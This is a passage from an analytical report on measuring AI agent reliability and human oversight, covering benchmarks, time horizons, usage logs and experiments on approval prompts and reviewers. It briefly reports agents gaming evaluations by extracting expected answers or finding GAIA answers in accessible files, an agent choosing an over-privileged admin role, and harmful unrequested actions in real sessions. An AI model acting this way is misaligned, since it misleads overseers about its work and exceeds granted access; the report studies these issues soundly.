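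The accidental metric was arguably more useful for a shop, because the share of tasks with the same result in every run is easy to interpret. The corrected score also slightly overstates agents' consistency when there are few runs. An agent that decided every refund by tossing a coin would average 0.2 over five runs, because some of the tosses would match by chance. Princeton University chose the corrected score to describe the runs that took place, not to estimate an underlying rate.

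Neither formula distinguishes consistent success from consistent failure. The least accurate agent in the tracker, which gets 17% of tasks right, scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, while an agent that gets half the tasks right scores 0.55.

### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

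The tracker's data support this, with some qualifications. Accuracy among the 15 agents ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the two rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92. Each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy is associated with about 0.026 more reliability, and whether that difference is small or large depends on how the reliability score works.

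Every agent scores at least 0.84 on robustness, which makes up a third of the total score, so that part has little room to improve. This makes progress look slower than it might on a harder test, and Rabanser and colleagues say that robustness needs better benchmarks.

Predictability has the opposite problem, because an overconfident agent's Brier score rises with its accuracy. An agent that reports 95% confidence on every task scores 0.55 if it gets half of them right and 0.82 if it gets 80% right, though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Some of the measured gain in reliability is therefore the gain in accuracy counted again.

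Outcome consistency seems to have improved among the most accurate agents. The top four by accuracy score between 0.81 and 0.87, and all the others except the least accurate score 0.73 or less. However, an agent whose runs split four to one on 30% of tasks would still score 0.81, and few shops would want identical customers to get different answers that often.

The samples are also small, with each tau-bench task making up nearly 4% of the total. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. While preparing the final version, the team discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file they could open and on several websites. An agent that did so would have seemed both accurate and consistent. The team blocked this access and fixed a separate fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

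The overall score is therefore weak evidence of a general lag. The evidence is stronger for discrimination, where the best agent scores only 0.75 and the most accurate agent scores 0.54, barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

### How long a task agents can finish

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

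The estimates became much less certain as they grew. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the agent fails. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, but still only 31 of its 228 tasks were that long. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set.

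The 80% horizon is less affected by the shortage of long tasks, but it is ambiguous. It can mean the length at which an agent gets a typical task right 80% of the time, or the length at which it gets 80% of all runs right. These lengths differ because some tasks of a given length are much harder than others. In a reanalysis by Moss, which Zhao cites, accounting for this variation changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. A manager would be badly misled by assuming that an agent with an 80% horizon of one hour has an 80% chance of completing each one-hour task.

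Scoring decisions can matter as much. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that in some runs the model had extracted information about the expected answers instead of solving the task. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that METR's estimate is about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting such runs as failures seems right for a business deciding whether it can leave the agent alone, since the agent didn't do the work it was given.

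In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new set that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

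Results were weaker on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

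One explanation for the gap is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when software can check the answer. Without such a check, reliability is also harder to measure. If two graders disagree about whether a test design is good, an agent that produces the same design twice may pass once and fail once. To tell whether the agent or the grading is inconsistent, researchers need several people to score the same piece of work.

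### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A time horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. METR's usual curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with human time.

Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty hardly changes between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises more or less as METR assumes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Their estimates predicted results on held-out types of task better than the standard curve did on all 12 of their scoring measures. Most of the improvement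 in prediction came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

This does not overturn the main trend of exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting task difficulty into human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. METR's chart may therefore rank and space the models well even where its unit, hours of human work, is wrong.

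For current agents, the problem is more likely to arise with the longest tasks. There is no particular reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily as researchers add tasks that take a week or a month. If it levels off again, a model could double its time horizon with very little improvement, and if it rises more steeply, a model could make real progress while its horizon barely grows.

The flat stretch could matter to a refund desk, where most cases probably take an employee between 2 and 30 minutes. If the pattern carries over from software tasks, which nobody has established, the agent is no more likely to fail on a 25-minute refund than on a 5-minute one. Sending the long cases to staff would then be a poor way to divide the work.

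### Whether agents know when to ask

Alternatively, the agent can decide which cases to hand over. Suppose an employee costs the shop $5 per case and a wrong refund by the agent costs $60. The agent should then hand over any case where its chance of being wrong exceeds 5/60, or about 8%. An agent that gets 80% of its cases right but reports 95% confidence in all of them will never hand one over.

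Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models and that Claude models are the best calibrated on both benchmarks. But calibration alone doesn't help an agent choose which cases to hand over. An agent that gets 80% of refunds right and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which refunds are wrong. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence when the agent is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

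The most accurate agent in the tracker gets 80% of tasks right, but its confidence estimates score worse than if it had stated 80% confidence on every task. Its Brier score is 0.81 (higher is better here), and the constant estimate would have scored 0.84. Nine of the 15 agents score below 0.75, which an agent could get by always stating 50% confidence.

For a rough estimate of the practical difference, suppose the shop sends staff the 20% of cases in which the agent is least confident, and the confidence ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. With discrimination of 0.75, the best in the tracker, and accuracy of 75%, staff would receive about 42% of the agent's errors. With discrimination of 0.54 and accuracy of 80%, they would receive about 23%, compared with 20% if the shop picked cases at random.

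The agent also gave these confidence ratings only after it had finished. They could help a supervisor choose which closed cases to review, but they would come too late to stop a doubtful refund from being paid. On hard GAIA tasks, Gemini and many Claude models took more actions than usual, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "try harder" strategy. This is reasonable on a test where nobody is available to help, but in a shop an agent could make twenty more attempts at a case that an employee would settle in a minute.

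Ordinary benchmark scores give developers little reason to train agents to ask questions or hand cases to a person. One agent might get 80 of 100 refunds right and 20 wrong, while another gets 75 right and 3 wrong and hands the other 22 to a person. The first agent has the higher success rate, but at the costs above, its errors lose the shop $1,200, while the second agent's errors and handovers together cost $290. None of the twelve reliability metrics counts good or needless questions either, although tau-bench agents can ask the customer questions.

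### What benchmarks leave out

Real work is less tidy than a benchmark. Lee writes that tasks at work depend on other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results reveal almost nothing about whether AI could replace large numbers of workers. Witkin draws on differences between the test tasks and real work that METR itself lists: software scores every test task, no other agents are involved, resources such as money or time are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a single mistake.

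METR's own follow-up work gives the objection some support. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR also bases its human completion times on skilled people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the project would be faster, so a task listed as two hours may take that employee less time.

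On the same task set, the same kind of agent went from minutes to days of work in under four years. Some of that improvement probably carries over to other work, but the level of performance does not carry over neatly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to much shorter horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google.

Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues found that nearly all agents looked better calibrated and safer on the 26 sound tau-bench tasks than on the full set. An agent that is confidently right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Such errors are common. OpenAI found serious faults in 59% of the problems it examined in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, before it stopped reporting scores on that benchmark.

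Benchmarks involve no real money or customers. A wrong refund on tau-bench lowers the agent's score, and the next run starts from a clean copy of the data. In real customer service, the customer may already have spent the money, and other people may have acted on the altered record. A language model assigns tau-bench's severity ratings by reading the run, which is a reasonable way to sort errors but can't measure the harm they would have caused.

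Benchmark tests also leave out the people who would help an agent halfway through a task. METR runs its agents without human help, so a misunderstanding that one sentence could have cleared up counts as a complete failure. Suppose an agent working alone fails 30 of 100 refunds, 20 of them because it doesn't know which of two kettles the customer means. Its benchmark score is 70%, but it could complete 90 of the refunds if it noticed the ambiguity and had an employee to ask.

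## Usage records: how often people step in

Companies that run agents for customers or staff keep logs, which show agents working alongside people who can answer, object or take over. These logs cover far more work than any benchmark, and most of that work is real. The logs' main weakness is that they can't show what would have happened if a person had stepped in earlier, later or not at all.

Anthropic used two sets of logs for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. One came from its own product, Claude Code, where it could follow each session from start to finish. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can't reliably link those calls into sessions, so it judged each one from its immediate context. Because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records themselves,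 they had Claude classify how complex each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved. They checked those classifications against internal data where they could.

### How supervision changes with experience

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

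Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic reads the two trends as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

Closer watching is a plausible explanation for the higher interruption rate, but not the only one. Users on full auto-approval get no prompt to refuse, so they can only stop an action they dislike by interrupting, and some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

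The most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would show how much each of them changed.

### Why agents stop and why people interrupt

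Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
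| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Interruptions are therefore a poor measure of errors. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. The true error rate could be higher, because users don't interrupt over mistakes they don't notice.

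Many of Claude's own stops would remain even if it never made a mistake. A perfectly reliable agent would still have to stop when it lacks a password or when the user needs to choose between two good designs. Companies could remove some of these stops without a better model, by granting access in advance or writing clearer requests.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or needlessly. An agent could produce the same pattern just by recognising that a request is complicated, without any idea of where it will go wrong. A better test would be to count how often the answers changed what the agent did next.

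### Other companies' agents

Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls in the API sample. It treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when nobody was, for example when the agent was processing a message that a person had written. When Claude judged that nobody was involved, manual checks nearly always confirmed it. The figures can also miss human involvement, since a customer's staff may review the work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

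The 73% is a share of actions, so a coding agent that edits 200 files counts 40 times as much in the sample as a refund agent that makes five calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and customer service for a few percent at most.

People were less involved in complex work. By Claude's classification, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run). Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

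Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent makes an irreversible call about once every 125 calls, so a long task could easily include several. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. A coding agent can usually restore a file, but at the refund desk at least one step in five is irreversible, because the email can't be unsent. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether a trade or a data transfer really took place, so some of the calls may have come from tests.

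### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026).

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through without reading, but careful users could have the same rate. If three in every hundred commands are harmful, users who refuse exactly those three approve 97%, and so do users who refuse three at random and miss almost all the harmful ones. Telling the two groups apart requires planting commands known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

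Users' settings give stronger evidence of impatience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A rule that covers one safe command can be harmless, but 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The latter is nearly as broad in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

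A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. These sessions produce no prompts, so they don't count towards the 97%. That figure covers only people who still received prompts, for commands their own rules didn't already allow.

Plans are easier to judge than commands. The user reads a plan in ordinary language before any work has been done and can compare it with what they wanted. When a prompt appears in the middle of the work, the user may need to know what an obscure command does to files they haven't looked at. At the refund desk, a manager would more easily spot a mistake in "refund anything returned within 90 days" than find the wrongly paid refunds one by one.

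Developers may reject a good plan to ask for a small change or because they prefer another sound approach. Even so, the 39% suggests that people take a real part in decisions at this stage. Checking plans is also useful because most of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced came from a faulty plan or policy.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for making an automatic permission check the default. It therefore had a reason to emphasise how little the prompts achieve, though the raw counts don't depend on that argument.

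### Testing the deployment overhang

In its February study, Anthropic claimed that agents could handle more independence (the deployment overhang). Part of its evidence was the length of the longest turns in Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose smoothly from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, without a jump when a new model came out. Anthropic reasoned that if capability alone set the length, each new model would have produced a jump, so the existing models could probably have worked independently for longer than they did.

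Anthropic also compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes at the time, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. It warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because turn length measures how long the agent runs, while the time horizon measures how long the tasks take people. An agent might finish five hours of human work in 20 minutes, or spend 40 minutes waiting for a test to run. A faster model would shorten turns even if users gave it more freedom.

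Even if both figures were in the same units, the gap wouldn't show that people were too cautious. If an agent's risk of failing were the same in every minute of a task, a user who wanted it to succeed 90% of the time, instead of half the time, would limit it to tasks of about 45 minutes, roughly the length of the longest turns.

The smooth rise is also hard to interpret, because users may have come to trust the agent more, chosen bigger tasks or benefited from improvements to the product. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. A measure that changes with the mix of users is weak evidence of the model's limits. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

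Anthropic's records of its own staff are better evidence, because they include results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest category of tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. The extra independence therefore doesn't appear to have done harm overall. But the models and the product also improved during those months, so staff may have given agents as much independence as the agents could handle at each point, in which case there was no overhang.

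To test the claim properly, a company could randomly assign some users fewer interventions and compare the damage between groups. It could also look for interventions that make no difference. The approval records allow a rough version of this second test, since 97% of prompts didn't stop the action. If each prompt costs 20 cents of a developer's time, a hundred prompts cost $20 and produce three refusals, which is worthwhile if the average refusal prevents at least about $7 of harm. Refusals are likely to prevent that much harm for commands that touch a production database, but unlikely to for commands that rewrite a scratch file.

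There is probably an overhang for harmless, reversible actions in coding, where people answer many prompts for little benefit. The logs provide much less support for a general overhang, and almost none for work where actions are hard to undo.

### Unaided success at OpenAI

OpenAI's records come closer to measuring how much agents can do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that its research staff, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person.

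Success rates generally rose over the period, but agents often needed help. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Counting all successes would therefore greatly overstate how often agents can complete tasks of that length alone.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. METR's results on work that calls for judgement suggest that tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier.

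The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports estimated rates of success without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI revised its method after the September report, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series.

The rates vary greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar and from a Russian-language account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

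| Kind of work | Success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, so they may overlap with the narrower tasks. Monitoring may do well partly because it takes a person a long time but requires few difficult decisions. The number of hours a person needs is a weak guide to the difficulty of such work.

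These rates probably understate what the agents could have done alone. When a researcher steps in, the task no longer counts as an unaided success, even if the agent would have finished it anyway. Suppose an agent completes 46% of tasks alone and another 20% after someone intervenes. If nobody had intervened, it would have completed between 46% and 66%. But the classifier may count work as successful even though a researcher later has to correct it.

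Researchers also have less time for each agent than they used to. According to the Russian account, by October agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day, up from half a day earlier in the year. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising would have only about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. Under these conditions, a low intervention rate could be partly due to a lack of supervision.

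### Changes in what people delegate

OpenAI cautions that its success rates depend on which tasks researchers hand over, as well as on the quality of the models. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, the average success rate rises from 30% to 52%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of work. That rise is nearly as large as the one OpenAI measured on two- to four-hour tasks.

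There is some reason to suspect a shift of this kind. In September, OpenAI reported that the amount of agent work had grown in every category since January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two categories with the highest success rates in November. However, OpenAI measured that growth by how much text the agents produced across tasks of all lengths, so the figures don't show how the mix changed among tasks of two to four hours.

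Success rates can also understate an agent's progress, because researchers who see it succeed may give it harder tasks, which it completes less often. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but researchers can still choose harder tasks of the same length.

OpenAI could separate changes in the agents' reliability from changes in the mix of tasks by calculating the success rate for each kind of work every month and averaging those rates using March's mix. Without that calculation, the rise from 23% to 46% is good evidence that researchers get more unaided work out of agents than they did in March, but weaker evidence that the agents became twice as reliable.

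### Google's figures and Naam's argument

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for one of its models, includes a similar chart, but for only one period. The report concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research and development from end to end, though agents are automating some components of that work while people remain involved.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses records from Google and OpenAI to argue that benchmarks and forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam puts the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

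Naam compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Extending that relationship to newer models gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates the length of real tasks by more than a hundredfold.

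Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and about 27 times Google's.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If we treat the two groups of tasks as taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale), we can fit the Weibull curve to October's success rates of 46% and 35%. The curve gives an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes, close to Naam's figures, and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The same agents can therefore look limited to ten-minute tasks or able to do two-hour ones, depending on how reliable they need to be.

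The 10-minute figure is uncertain because it extends a curve far below the task lengths it was fitted to. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible for anybody, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 18 minutes, so a small share of impossible tasks can nearly halve the measured horizon. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a manager at a real company has to accept some of them.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. OpenAI's figures since March look less discouraging. In October, agents succeeded more often on four- to eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on two- to four-hour tasks (23%). The same rough curve gives a 50% horizon of about 35 minutes in March, so the horizon doubled roughly every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's trend. Growth may have slowed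 after June, or the result may depend on the choice of an 80% threshold. Changes in delegation affect both calculations.

### Replies to Naam

Part of the gap comes from measuring hours differently. An expert who knows a project may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR times. Naam mentions this and points out that the gap is larger than tenfold, but a full tenfold adjustment would reduce the ratios of 33 and 41 to about three and four. Interventions could explain some of the remainder, since a benchmark never records a failure just because somebody stepped in. Together these explanations could account for much of the gap, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

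Managers still can't use the benchmark horizon as a guide. If an agent fails because a request is ambiguous or a tool is broken, the task remains unfinished. Naam's comparison is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a task an agent can be left alone with, but it is weaker evidence of what the models can do or how quickly they are improving.

Commentators have used the two kinds of evidence to support opposite views of AI progress. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who expects rapid change because benchmark scores have grown exponentially. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written before Naam's post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relies on a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help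 with research probably caused most of the acceleration.

An agent that often fails without help can still speed up research. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour briefing an agent and checking its work on a task that would otherwise take three hours. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher saves about 53 minutes per task on average, even after doing the failed tasks by hand.

That saving depends on the researcher noticing every failure. If the researcher misses half of them, and each missed failure adds four hours once somebody discovers it, delegation takes about 12 minutes more per task than it saves.

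## Experiments on whether reviewers catch agents' mistakes

Human intervention helps only if someone notices that something is wrong, and usage logs can't show the mistakes that everyone missed. So researchers plant an error in an agent's work and count how many reviewers find it.

### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

The largest of these experiments accompanied Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to make an automatic permission check the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving it did no damage.

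Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. Having testers review the commands that the check allowed would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people reviewing commands after an automatic check may catch a smaller share of what it missed than their overall catch rate implies.

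Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would have made up a larger share of those who saw a dangerous command late, which would exaggerate the decline.

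Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in this result. The testers had none of their own files at risk. Developers working on their own projects might read prompts more carefully, though a developer with a deadline might not. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and many risky actions are harder to recognize. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky. The catch rate at work could be well above or below 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that figure to match the automatic check.

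A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused. A check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use and missed 17% of dangerous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found that this earlier version missed considerably more.

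Anthropic explains that Claude Code's check generally lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and that a model judges most of the rest. In one case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the check blocked Claude when it chose a role with full administrative control. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

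Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is some evidence that the result holds outside the test environment. However, users chose their own mode, and keeping manual approval for riskier projects could produce the same gap even if both methods worked equally well.

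Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. The day after Anthropic published it, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more outside confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

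If the supervisor at the refund desk caught only 13.6% of bad refunds, the break-even point for checking a refund would rise from $500 to about $3,700.

### Mistakes in work that looks finished

People who review finished work have more time than people who answer prompts, but they also miss many mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed them but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

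Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In one task, which resembled the refund desk, the agent wrote code to calculate a customer's balance, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but a reviewer could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

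The main problem was that people's checks often produced no evidence that could have exposed the defect. People did something beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, such as running the example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. But they produced such evidence in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

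Experts also miss errors planted in other people's work, so low catch rates are not limited to agents' work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which scientific peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

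### Why people miss mistakes

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed two related failures. People become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention and they monitor the automation less closely. Automation bias occurs when people let a system's output replace their own judgement, so they follow its advice when it is wrong or overlook problems it doesn't flag. Both failures affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

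The participants who took a passing test as proof of correct code fit this description. So do some of the drivers in a Volvo experiment described in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Almost 30% of the drivers let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

Attention also tends to fall during long, monotonous monitoring tasks, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images of luggage missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. This effect partly cancels the benefit of a more reliable agent. If reviewers missed errors in refunds at the same rates, an agent that improved from one error in ten refunds to one in a hundred would reduce uncaught errors from 1.6% of refunds to 0.3%, about a fivefold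 reduction instead of a tenfold one.

Users miss agents' mistakes partly because of the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them what the command would do.

People may also see approval prompts as something to get past, even when they review code carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so knowing about the risk is evidently not enough to make people review actions closely.

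Evidence of declining scrutiny outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on the software platform GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written code fell.

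Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. If the agents had improved, reviewers would also have approved more of the agents' code and found less to comment on, with no corresponding change for human code.

### What helps reviewers

More information in an approval prompt seems to help reviewers, but it also has a drawback. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows it contains the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

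| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
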